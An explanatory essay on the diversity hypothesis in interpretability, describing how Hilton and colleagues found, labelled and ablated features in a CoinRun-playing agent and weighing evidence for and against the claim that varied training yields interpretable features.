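# The diversity hypothesis about interpretable features in trained agents

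## What is CoinRun, and what is a feature of an agent that plays it?

The diversity hypothesis is the conjecture that a neural network tends to develop parts people can understand if and only if its training is varied enough. A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers. Training sets the weights that produce those numbers, so nobody knows in advance what any of them stand for, and interpretability research tries to find out. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network that plays a video game called CoinRun. They found parts of it that responded to coins, enemies and other objects, but only when the network had trained on many different layouts of the game. This result led them to propose the hypothesis.

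### The game

CoinRun is a simple platform game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed it at OpenAI to measure how well a trained player handles levels (layouts) it was not trained on, as described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player is called the agent, a word that covers both the program and the figure it moves around the screen. The figure starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary buzzsaws, enemies that pace left and right, and chasms with lava at the bottom, all of which kill on contact. There are also harmless boxes, which the agent can walk past or land on.

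A level ends when the agent dies, takes the coin, or reaches 1,000 timesteps. In each timestep, the agent receives an image and takes one action. The only reward is a fixed amount for taking the coin. The agent gets no points for speed or distance covered, and no penalty for dying beyond the loss of the coin.

At each timestep, the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel color image centered on its character and picks one of nine actions. Six move the character left or right, make it jump straight up or diagonally, or step it down from a box. The other three do nothing and exist only because CoinRun shares its controls with other games.

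A still image does not show velocity, which an agent needs to know in mid-air. The game therefore paints two small gray squares in the top left corner of the image. One shows horizontal velocity, from black for full speed left to white for full speed right, and the other shows vertical velocity, from black for down to white for up. Cobbe and Klimov's team also tried giving the agent several frames at once, or a memory, but it learned fastest with the squares. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, later included CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of 16 games, and left the squares out, which made the game significantly harder. Hilton and colleagues used the original version, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those from the Procgen version.

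### Policy, value and the coin

The agent learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. The agent acts, the game returns a new image and perhaps a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make rewarding actions more likely. A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. In CoinRun, it assigns a probability to each of the nine actions, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A value function estimates how much more reward the agent will receive from the present observation onward if it keeps following its policy.

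Rewards that lie further off count for less. Each timestep of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the value is the average, over everything that might happen next, of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one timestep later, and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, gives a worked case with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The agent has a reason to hurry even though the game itself offers no bonus for it.

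In CoinRun, that sum has at most one nonzero term, because the coin is the only reward. If the coin is worth 1, the sum is γ^T when the agent reaches it T timesteps from now, and zero when the agent dies first. The value is therefore the probability of reaching the coin multiplied by the average discount, γ^T, over the runs that succeed.

Cobbe and Klimov's team and Hilton's team both used γ = 0.999, which discounts future rewards only mildly. A coin 50 steps away is worth 0.95, and a coin 100 steps away is worth 0.90. (At γ = 0.99, a coin 100 steps away would be worth only 0.37, and the value would mostly measure distance.) The value function is therefore close to the probability of success, and a sudden drop in it usually means that something dangerous has come into view. But it also partly tracks how much of the level is left. A good player needs between 50 and 500 timesteps to finish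 a level, depending on its difficulty, and at 500 steps even certain success is worth only 0.61. A value of 0.9 can mean either a 90% chance of getting a coin that is right there or a certain coin about 105 steps away.

### Where the levels come from

A randomized program builds each CoinRun level, a technique called procedural generation. The program starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. It first picks one of three difficulty settings, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. It also chooses the platform types, where the boxes go, and the types and positions of the obstacles.

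Much else is the same in every level. The coin is always at the far right end, and gravity, jumping and enemy behavior follow the same few rules. Sprites, the pictures of objects, come from a small fixed set. The agent appears in a handful of colors and there are several enemy designs, but the program never draws a new kind of buzzsaw. CoinRun levels therefore vary in where objects are, but hardly at all in how they look or behave. The diversity hypothesis depends heavily on that difference.

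Procedural generation lets an experimenter decide how many levels an agent will train on. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues include a setting in the game's published code that restricts training to a fixed set of levels of any chosen size. Without it, the supply is practically unlimited, since there are about 4 billion seeds for generating levels. According to *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's announcement accompanying the game, an attempt at a level lasts 100 timesteps on average, and an agent with the unlimited supply met roughly 2 million levels in training, each once. Over the same number of attempts, an agent with only 100 levels would play each about 20,000 times.

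That much repetition gives an agent a second way to succeed. It can learn to jump when a buzzsaw is close, which works in any level, but it can also learn that jumping works next to a certain bit of wall in one particular level. The second way is memorization, which means succeeding on training cases through details particular to them, and it does not carry over to new cases. Memorization is nearly useless when the supply of levels is unlimited, because the same level hardly ever comes back.

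The usual way to detect memorization is to test the agent on levels it has not trained on. The generalization gap is the difference between its success rates on training levels and unseen levels. In experiments by Cobbe and Klimov's team, agents trained on 500 levels completed 99.2% of those levels and 80.3% of unseen levels, a gap of about 19 percentage points. The same kind of agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels completed about 98% of both. The 500-level agents had clearly learned something general, or they would have failed far more of the unseen levels, so one network can both memorize and generalize. Because the gap measures only behavior, it can show that an agent relies on particulars of its training levels, but not which particulars or where they are in the network.

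### The network and its features

Hilton and colleagues used a convolutional network, the standard type for images. A convolutional layer slides a small window over its input. At each position, it multiplies the numbers in the window by a set of weights, adds up the products, and replaces any negative total with zero. The resulting number is an activation. The weights are the same at every position, so each set produces a map of activations that shows where in the image a certain pattern occurs and how strongly. A layer has many of these maps, called channels, each with its own weights.

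The first layer of the CoinRun network has 16 channels and a window of 7 by 7 pixels. The other four convolutional layers each have 32 channels and apply 5 by 5 windows to the channels of the previous layer. A single channel in the third layer therefore has 800 weights, 25 for each of the 32 channels in the second layer. Pooling steps after the first, third, fourth and fifth layers merge neighboring positions, which makes the maps smaller. Three fully connected layers then produce ten numbers, of which one is the value and the other nine determine the probabilities of the nine actions.

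Each position in the third layer has 32 activations, one per channel, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 32-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on taking image networks apart piece by piece, proposes that the basic units of a network are directions in such a space. A direction is a weighted combination of channels. For example, a direction might give weight 0.8 to channel 5, weight 0.6 to channel 12 and zero to the rest. If channel 5 has an activation of 2 and channel 12 an activation of 1, the combination comes to 2.2. From here on, a feature means a direction of this kind, treated as one unit of what the network represents. In the simplest case, all the weight is on a single channel.

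Looking at channels one by one often works, but a single channel can mix several things. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no common property that they could find. In such cases, a combination of channels may separate the different things better.

A feature gives a number for any image, whether or not the number means anything to a person. A feature is interpretable if a person can consistently describe its activity and effect, for example "high where there is a buzzsaw, and lowers the value". How strictly researchers check such descriptions varies a lot between studies.

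Hilton's team trained the network for about 2 billion timesteps, or roughly 20 million levels at 100 timesteps per level. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function had predicted and less likely if worse, while keeping each adjustment small. The finished agent failed about 1 level in 200. It has no memory and chooses each action from the current image alone. The researchers designed it this way so that they could explain any decision without displaying several frames at once. As a result, the agent can't account for an obstacle that is out of view, even briefly.

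Hilton's team also made other changes to the network so that it would be easier to interpret. They based it on the network in *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), a system for training agents on many machines at once. They removed the shortcuts that let information skip layers, and they changed the pooling to blend neighboring activations instead of keeping only the largest. The most important change seemed to be using 5 convolutional layers instead of the 12 they count in the original, though Espeholt and colleagues give 15 for their larger network. With 12 layers, the features that pick out objects were spread over several layers and mixed with others that were harder to interpret, while with 5 they were concentrated in the third layer, which the researchers call 2b. The smaller network needed larger batches of experience in training to play as well.

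*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later project on the Procgen game Heist, adopted the same reduction to five layers because it left less to analyze. That agent also mastered its game.

So the CoinRun agent was readable partly because of its design, not only because of its varied training. But the design does not explain why the features were so much harder to read when the researchers trained on only 100 levels instead of many.

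In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Chris Olah, a co-author of both the CoinRun study and *Zoom In*, had already observed that agents for Atari games seemed largely not to learn features that track anything meaningful, whereas networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, typically did. Atari games and photographs differ in too many ways for that comparison to explain much. CoinRun allows a narrower comparison for studying why one agent's features make sense to people and another's do not, because the game stays the same while the number of training levels changes.

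## How were the agent's features found, and were they real?

Hilton's team measured how much each activation in layer 2b, the third convolutional layer, raised or lowered the value function, which is the agent's estimate of its success. They grouped the activations with the most effect into a few features and named each feature by looking at the game images in which it was most active. Then they deleted two of the features from the network, one at a time, and counted how often the agent died from each cause.

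### Dividing the value among activations

Layer 2b divides the network into two parts. The first, A, turns an image x into the layer's activations, a = A(x). The second, F, turns those activations into the value, so V(x) = F(A(x)). An attribution divides the output of F among the activations, giving each a positive share if it raised the value and a negative share if it lowered it.

The simplest method multiplies each activation by its gradient, the rate at which the output would change if that activation alone grew slightly. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) used this approximation to study an image classifier. The method is exact when the output is a weighted sum of the activations, but it can fail badly when the output flattens out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function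 that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, takes the gradient at every point on the way from some baseline to the actual input. Hilton's team applied it to the hidden layer. As the baseline they chose a layer with all activations at zero, and they moved from there to a in a straight line, so the points along the way are αa, with α running from 0 to 1. The attribution to activation i is then

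aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

Each share is the activation multiplied by its average gradient along the path. The shares add up to F(a) − F(0), or V(x) − F(0), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. By the chain rule, F(αa) changes with α at a rate equal to the sum of all the products aᵢ × ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa), and integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in F.

The function F(a₁, a₂) = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1) stays at zero until the two activations sum to more than 1. When both are 1, the output is 1. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both gradients are 0 for the first half and 1 for the second half, so each activation gets a share of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the shares add up to the true change of 1. Multiplying gradient by activation uses only the end of the path, where both gradients are 1, so each activation gets a share of 1 and the total is 2, twice the true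 change.

Hilton's team replaced the integral with an average over ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. In the example, the gradient is 1 at five of those points and 0 at the other five (counting the kink as 0), so the average is again 0.5.

The choice of baseline affects what the shares mean. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that one can ignore the baseline and treat the shares as parts of the output itself. In the CoinRun network, the output at the baseline, F(0), was about as large as the average value. A positive attribution therefore means roughly that something makes the agent's prospects better than usual, and a negative one that it makes them worse. Hilton's team call these "good news" and "bad news". Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, uses integrated gradients between hidden layers and concedes in its post *Interpretability*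 that it has no principled way to choose the baseline.

Methods that get the total right can still divide it differently. If F is the smaller of two activations, with values 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the activation with value 1. An older method from economics, which averages over the possible orders of switching the activations on, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Apollo Research argue that only the straight path gives consistent results when the same layer is described in different coordinates, which is an advantage if features are directions and not just channels. But one reader replied that completeness, the property that the shares add up to the total, isn't worth wanting. Attributions of this kind are a reasonable way to find candidates for important features, but they do not establish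 what would happen if a feature were missing.

### From attributions to a few features

For each image, the method gives an attribution for every channel at every position in the layer. Most of these many thousands of numbers are negligible. In one frame that Hilton's team examined, ten position-channel pairs accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. But to follow the agent through a whole level, a person needs a short list of features that stays the same from frame to frame.

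The researchers sampled a few thousand observations, spaced well apart, from the agent's play. They arranged the attributions in a large matrix with one row for each position in each observation and one column for each of the 32 channels. The matrix does not include where in the image each row came from.

They then applied non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a non-negative matrix as the product of two smaller non-negative matrices, W and H. Each row of H is a feature, a list of 32 channel weights. Each row of W gives the amount of every feature at one position. Because no entry is negative, features can't cancel each other. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says that this restriction makes the approximation less efficient, but that the resulting groups seem more independent and more meaningful.

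Attributions can be negative, so Hilton's team first split the matrix into its positive and negative parts, dropped the minus signs, and stacked one part on top of the other. The table shows this for three positions and three channels, using invented attributions in hundredths. They are (4, 2, 0) at a coin, (0, 0, −6) at a buzzsaw, and (2, 1, −3) where a coin and a buzzsaw are close together.

| Position | Part | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Amount of feature A | Amount of feature B |
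|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Positive | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw | Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | Positive | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin | Negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw | Negative | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | Negative | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Here feature A is (2, 1, 0) and feature B is (0, 0, 3). Two units of A give (4, 2, 0), the first row, and two units of B give (0, 0, 6), the fifth. Real data never fit this neatly, so the algorithm looks for the closest approximation. Because the positive and negative parts are stacked as rows, each channel has a single column for both. The researchers could instead have put the negative parts in extra columns, which would have counted each channel as two.

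Hilton's team also ran NMF on the activations themselves. The factorization prioritizes reproducing large values, but a channel can be very active without affecting the output. The first four features they list from the activations were short walls, the velocity square or the left edge of the screen, long walls, and the left ends of platforms. When they reduced the attributions to four features instead, they got buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right, all of which affect whether the agent survives and gets its reward.

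*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already suggested factorizing attributions to find out what caused a network's behavior, but its groups applied to one image at a time. The CoinRun features apply to every frame. This matters because, as Apollo Research point out, the direction relevant to the output for a single data point is trivially the one in which the activations point. Every input would then have its own feature. Only a large sample can reveal directions that the network uses repeatedly.

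Newer evidence also favors using attributions over activations. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, computed integrated gradients for the hidden layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 photographs, also with ten steps. In place of NMF they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active units. They found groups of channels separately from the attributions and from the activations, then removed the channels with the most weight in the groups that best matched a given class. The attribution-based groups identified the necessary channels more reliably, so fewer removals stopped the network from recognizing the class. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected.

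In CoinRun, each feature had nearly all its weight on one of the 32 channels, whether NMF ran on activations or on attributions. The factorization therefore mostly picked out the channels that mattered and did little to combine them, so if a channel mixes two things, the feature mixes them as well. For the image classifier AlexNet, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) presents evidence that single neurons make worse units of explanation than principal components, which are the directions in which activations vary most.

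Later researchers have kept the general approach and changed the factorization. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, apply a version that permits some negative numbers to the activations of language models. Hilton proposed a replacement in 2024 that does not depend on which axes one uses to describe the layer, whereas NMF depends on the channels. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, describe it as principal component analysis weighted by sensitivity. It looks for a projection P onto a few directions that keeps

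Tr((I − P) Σ (I − P)ᵀ Γ)

as small as possible. Σ records how the data vary, Γ records how strongly the output responds to changes in each direction, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The expression measures the variation that P throws away, counting it more heavily where the output is sensitive to it. Lintunen and Machado used the method on the pixels that their agent receives in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The resulting maps highlighted keys, doors, skulls and laser gates.

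### Putting names to the features

A feature's channel weights do not show what it responds to. The standard way to find out was to start with an image of random noise and adjust it until it strongly activated the feature, but in CoinRun this produced only clouds of color. Hilton's team instead ran a few thousand real observations through the network, found the places where a feature was most active, and cut out the image patch around each one. They limited how many patches could come from the same position so that the examples would vary. A person then looked at the patches and wrote a label.

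The researchers published labels for 16 features from the activation-based factorization. Many are specific, such as "Coin", "Left edge of box" and "Top left corner of box". Four contain "or", as in "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and one of those four ends in a question mark.

Part of the ambiguity comes from the screen's fixed layout. Objects can appear anywhere in a photograph, but in CoinRun the agent is always in the center and the velocity squares are always in the top left corner. A channel can therefore respond to velocity in that corner and to something unrelated everywhere else, because position distinguishes the two signals. To catch such cases, Hilton's team made a second kind of picture. For each position, they found the observation in which the feature was most active there, then assembled the patches from those observations into a single image.

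For the coin feature, the left half of this image was mostly blank, since coins never appear to the left of the agent. But the top left corner showed white squares, the sign for full speed to the right. The "coin" feature was therefore also a speed feature, which a handful of top examples might never have revealed.

Hilton later warned of a more general problem with labels based on the strongest examples. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 at the edge of any platform, and 4 if a buzzsaw is also next to it. In a large sample, the strongest examples will all contain buzzsaws, so a person will probably label the feature a buzzsaw detector, although it mostly tracks platforms. Hilton thought something like this had happened with the "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature. All of its top examples include a buzzsaw, but over whole runs of play it is often active at platforms with no buzzsaw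 nearby. Looking at ordinary examples as well as extreme ones would catch this kind of error.

### Removing a feature

Labels and attributions both describe correlations. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a study of agents that had learned to seek the wrong object, cites work by Atrey and colleagues (2019) showing that maps of important image regions are not enough to explain an agent's behavior. Explaining it also requires changing something and observing the result.

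Hilton's team did this by editing the weights. If v is the direction of a feature, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes whatever part of an activation vector lies along v and leaves the rest alone. In the earlier example, a direction with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 had a value of 2.2 for activations of 2 and 1. The projection subtracts 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32), which leaves (0.24, −0.32), and the feature now comes to 0.8 × 0.24 − 0.6 × 0.32 = 0. The researchers multiplied this projection into the weights of the next convolutional layer, so that the layer could no longer receive the feature at any position. Since the CoinRun features lay close to single channels, the edit amounted to disconnecting one channel. And since the network has no shortcuts around its layers, nothing further on could receive the feature by another path.

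The researchers made one agent blind to the buzzsaw feature and another blind to the feature for enemies moving left, and tested each on 10,000 levels. They also tested the original agent in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
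| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent died on buzzsaws in 1,276 levels instead of 37, but it avoided enemies as well as before. Removing the enemy feature increased deaths from left-moving enemies almost thirtyfold and didn't affect how the agent handled buzzsaws. If deleting a channel simply damaged the agent, all kinds of failure should have become more common. The only sizable side effect was a rise in deaths from right-moving enemies, from 0.12% to 0.97%, possibly because enemies can turn around after the agent should react but before the collision.

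This is the strongest evidence in the study that the features were real, because the researchers predicted a specific kind of failure from a label and that failure appeared. Hilton's team had found the features through the value function, but the test shows that the policy also uses them. The value function plays no part in choosing actions after training, so an edit that affected only the value would have left the death rate unchanged.

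Deleting the feature only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws, though. Making buzzsaws invisible raised the rate of deaths on them by about 32 percentage points, while deleting the feature raised it by about 12, or 39% as much. Repeating the editing procedure increased that share to around 50% at best before the agent's other abilities began to suffer. The network evidently has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

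The label correctly describes what the feature does, but the network also detects buzzsaws in other ways. This matters for the diversity hypothesis because the method can miss parts of a network that affect behavior. If it finds no interpretable features in another agent, that agent may still have some.

The causal test also covered only two features. Hilton's team did not delete the coin feature or the features for boxes and platforms. When they later compared agents trained on different numbers of levels, they relied on people's scores.

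### Hallucinations and odd attributions

After naming the features, the researchers colored them in over a recording of the agent's play to see what raised or lowered the value. They used this to explain several deaths. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far to the right, and by the time the buzzsaw came back into view, it was too late to dodge. In another, the agent pressed down to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. Hilton's team say they picked these examples by hand.

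They also searched for errors in the value function by finding moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the function had predicted. This led them to two cases in which a feature responded to something that was not there, which they call hallucinations.

In one case, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single timestep because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to appear next to a wall. In the other, the value fell from 94% to 85%, again for one timestep, when the buzzsaw feature responded to the gray-blue agent crouching against a mottled background. The image also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the drop came from the feature's response to the agent. Both episodes were too short to change what the agent did.

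Mistakes like these count in favor of the labels. A yellow-brown curve beside a wall looks like a coin at 64 by 64 pixels, and the value moved in the same direction as it would have for a coin. The mistakes also suggest that the detectors are crude. Hilton's team suspect that the network finds objects by small pixel patterns, which would also explain why most of the attribution falls on so few positions. But two incidents explained after the fact cannot show how often the display would correctly explain an error.

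The buzzsaw hallucination also exposed a weakness in the method. In that frame, most of the features had large positive and negative attributions at once, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. In such frames, a significant part of the attribution often lay outside all of the NMF features, and the display could only show it as an unexplained residual. This is possibly because NMF gives every frame in the sample the same weight, so rare and unusual frames have little influence on which features it finds. Those are often the frames where something has gone wrong and an explanation would be most useful.

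The sign of a feature's attribution was sometimes puzzling in ordinary frames as well. Coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative, but in one frame the buzzsaw feature was positive at one position and negative right next to it. Hilton's team's best guess is that this happens because some cues nearly always occur together. For example, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network can add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or 3% for the coin and −1% for the wall. Both work equally well in training, but an observer who saw the −1% might conclude that walls are a bad sign.

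The same correlation makes the coin feature hard to interpret. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained on levels with the coin in its usual place and then played levels with it somewhere else. They often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The same group found that the published agent from Hilton's team did the same in these altered levels. When they recomputed the attributions there, the coin's attribution was generally no longer positive.

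Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as heading for the end of the level, but had reservations about the attributions. The altered levels came from the Procgen version of the game, which lacks the velocity squares, so the images differed from the training images in more than the position of the coin. The group had also used the altered levels to choose the features and compute the attributions. A coin feature might still have had some attribution in those levels, but too little for NMF to select it.

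## What exactly does the diversity hypothesis claim?

According to Hilton and colleagues' hypothesis, a network tends to develop interpretable features at a particular level of abstraction if, and only if, its training distribution is "diverse enough" at the same level. The training distribution is the range of situations an agent meets in training and how often each occurs. A level of abstraction is the kind of thing a description is about, such as pixels and edges, objects and their positions, or rules and plans.

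The hypothesis is that interpretable features tend to arise when training is diverse enough (the "if" half) and tend not to arise otherwise (the "only if" half). Because both halves describe tendencies, a single exception would not refute either. Both also concern only whether interpretable features appear, so uninterpretable ones may exist alongside them. For example, even after training on practically unlimited levels, the CoinRun agent could detect buzzsaws in some way that the buzzsaw feature did not account for. Hilton and colleagues leave open whether hard-to-interpret features remain after diverse training, and whether such features resemble the "non-robust features" that some researchers use to explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier.

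### The argument behind each half

The argument for "only if" depends on how easily a person can describe a feature. Someone who looks at the strongest examples of a memorized feature, such as one for a certain bit of wall, will see a bit of wall but no general rule. A feature that responds to buzzsaws wherever they appear is much easier to name. But there is no reason to expect training to favor the general feature unless the levels vary so much that memorization no longer works well.

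Hilton and colleagues are more cautious about the "if" direction. They don't expect it to hold strictly, because a feature must also matter to the task. For example, the agent would have no use for a cloud feature even if the game drew endlessly varied clouds in the background. But they expect it to hold very often in practice, because they think a lack of diversity is usually what limits generalization.

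Generalization is therefore the middle step in both halves of the hypothesis. Diversity leads to features that work in new levels, and people can usually make sense of such features. In the other direction, interpretable features have to be general, and general features need diversity, though each step in either direction can fail.

Diversity does not produce the expected general feature if some shortcut works across all the variation. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a network that learns to recognize cows in photographs that always contain grass. Training tends to find the smallest set of features that solves the task, and detecting grass would still solve it if more photographs of cows on grass were added.

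In CoinRun, the coin and the long wall at the end of a level always appear together, like the cows and grass in the earlier example, so an agent could find the end without recognizing a coin. On the strictest reading of the cow argument, the network should have had no coin feature, but it did have one. Even so, the agent often ran past coins that researchers had moved elsewhere. Training evidently does not always produce only the smallest set of features needed, and a feature that people can recognize may play a different part in the agent's behavior from the one they expect.

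General features might also arise without diverse data. The same work on feature learning describes a procedure that trains a network, records the main directions in its weights, and trains again while blocking those directions. In an extreme case of the shortcut problem, this brought out further features from the same data. If such features were interpretable, the "only if" claim would hold for ordinary training but not for training in general. Hilton and colleagues also raise the possibility that big enough models might get interpretable features without diversity through double descent, a pattern in which test performance worsens and then improves again as models grow.

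The step from generalization to interpretability looks weaker to me than the step before it.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns that pixel's color, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. An open-ended evolutionary search produced one network, which drew a skull. Ordinary gradient descent then produced a second network that drew the same skull.

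The two networks were very different inside. The evolved network's units mostly corresponded to separate, sensible parts of the picture. The other network scattered the information for a single concept across disconnected pieces, which also interfered with unrelated concepts. Both networks gave the same output for every input, so no test of behavior could tell them apart. Correct behavior on every input therefore does not guarantee interpretable features. But each network learned only one picture, and Kumar and colleagues think the disorder is most likely when training pursues a single fixed objective. The result does not show what more varied training would have done.

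*Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) provides a case from CoinRun itself, using networks that predicted rewards instead of playing the game. Each network took two successive images as input and predicted the reward, which was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. The data came from 9,925 plays of the game. On test data, one network had a mean squared error of 0.046, whereas always guessing the average reward would have given 0.92.

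But the usual tools revealed little that made sense. Images optimized to maximize the predicted reward looked close to random, and their predicted reward averaged about 700. Filan also trained linear probes, which estimate a chosen quantity from a layer's activations, to recover the distance between the agent and the coin. Even in the best layer, using only images that showed the coin, the probe's error was about half that of always guessing the average distance.

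This is weaker evidence against the "if" half than it seems. Filan did not use the combination of matrix factorization and real game images that had worked on the CoinRun agent. A network could also predict the reward without measuring distance, since it only has to recognize contact. The levels varied, but the moment of contact looked much the same in all of them. When Filan edited images so that the agent jumped up to a coin overhead, the average predicted reward fell from 9.7 to 0.15. The training data may not have been diverse in the respect that mattered for this task.

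### "At a given level of abstraction"

The hypothesis would be much easier to refute if it didn't refer to levels of abstraction, because the CoinRun agent's layers differed in how interpretable they were. Hilton and colleagues found it much harder to identify interpretable features outside layer 2b. They noticed that this layer detects the positions of objects, which are also what the game randomizes.

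| Level of abstraction | Variety in CoinRun | What the features look like |
|---|---|---|
| Visual patterns | A handful of sprites | Early layers: mostly memorized color configurations |
| Objects and positions | A new layout in every level | Layer 2b: coins, buzzsaws, enemies, platforms |
| Rules of the game | A few simple rules, always the same | Late layers: mixtures of object combinations that are hard to decipher |

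A small fixed set of sprites explains the early layers well. The network can find a buzzsaw by looking for a few pixels of the right gray in the right arrangement, because every buzzsaw has them, so it doesn't need a general notion of a curved or jagged edge. For the late layers, the hypothesis is that the network could get by with a collection of responses to particular combinations of objects. Gravity and enemies always worked in the same way, so it never had to learn how they work in general.

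The match is suggestive, but it comes from one network design and one game. The researchers formed the hypothesis after seeing this match, so the match cannot also serve as a test of it. Several other explanations would predict the same pattern.

Depth may also affect which features a layer learns. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, recommends thinking of a network as three parts, which process the raw input, analyze the result and turn it into actions. On this view, objects are represented in the middle part regardless of what the game randomizes. The window sizes in the CoinRun network fit this view. With pooling included, one position in the first layer depends on a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, one in layer 2b on a patch of 24 by 24, and one in the fourth layer on a patch of 42 by 42. In the fifth layer, the patch is larger than the whole 64 by 64 image. Layer 2b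 may be good at single objects because its patches are big enough to contain one but too small to contain much else.

The narrow design could matter too. With at most 32 channels in a layer, a channel may have to serve several functions. *200 COP in MI* mentions that small image models have generally been harder to interpret than larger ones. Filan's reward networks had between 96 and 384 channels per layer and still gave unreadable visualizations, so width alone evidently doesn't make a network interpretable. But those networks had a different task, so their results don't show how interpretable a wider version of the agent would be.

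The tools may also be better at showing objects than other kinds of features. A small patch cut from a game image shows a coin clearly, but it is much worse at showing that an enemy will arrive just as the agent lands, which depends on several objects and on velocity. Hilton and colleagues themselves ask whether any example-based method could reveal such features. Some late features might therefore be orderly and only look like a jumble in patches.

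When the researchers cut the number of training levels but kept the network and the tools the same, the features in layer 2b became much harder to interpret. None of the three explanations above accounts for this result, but they do weaken the claim about abstraction. Varied layouts could be necessary for object features even if they have nothing to do with why the early and late layers are hard to interpret.

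### Clouds of color

The most direct evidence against the hypothesis comes from Hilton and colleagues themselves. They used gradient-based feature visualization, which optimizes images to activate a feature, and got clouds of color from every layer of the CoinRun agent except the first. The same method gives detailed and often recognizable images in GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. The agent's first layer gave simple patterns comparable to GoogLeNet's.

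The researchers tried several changes to the method. The image is normally shifted slightly between adjustments so that the result doesn't depend on exact pixel positions, and they tried larger and smaller shifts. The clouds tended toward pure colors such as black, magenta and cyan, so they added a penalty on strong activations in the first layer. This shrank the purely colored area but didn't otherwise help. They also tried exaggerating whatever the network detected in a real image, and visualizing combinations of channels instead of single ones.

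Then they retrained the agent on a version of the game with procedurally generated sprites, so that the objects varied in appearance. They also tried adding noise to the images, either separately for each pixel or in correlated patches, and experimented briefly with adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs designed to fool it. None of these changes had a noticeable effect on the visualizations.

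The new sprites are the main problem for the hypothesis. They add diversity at the level of visual patterns, the level of abstraction where the game had lacked it, so interpretable visual features should have tended to follow. However, the experiment judged the features by only one kind of picture, and the method used to make it had also failed on layer 2b, where other methods found interpretable features.

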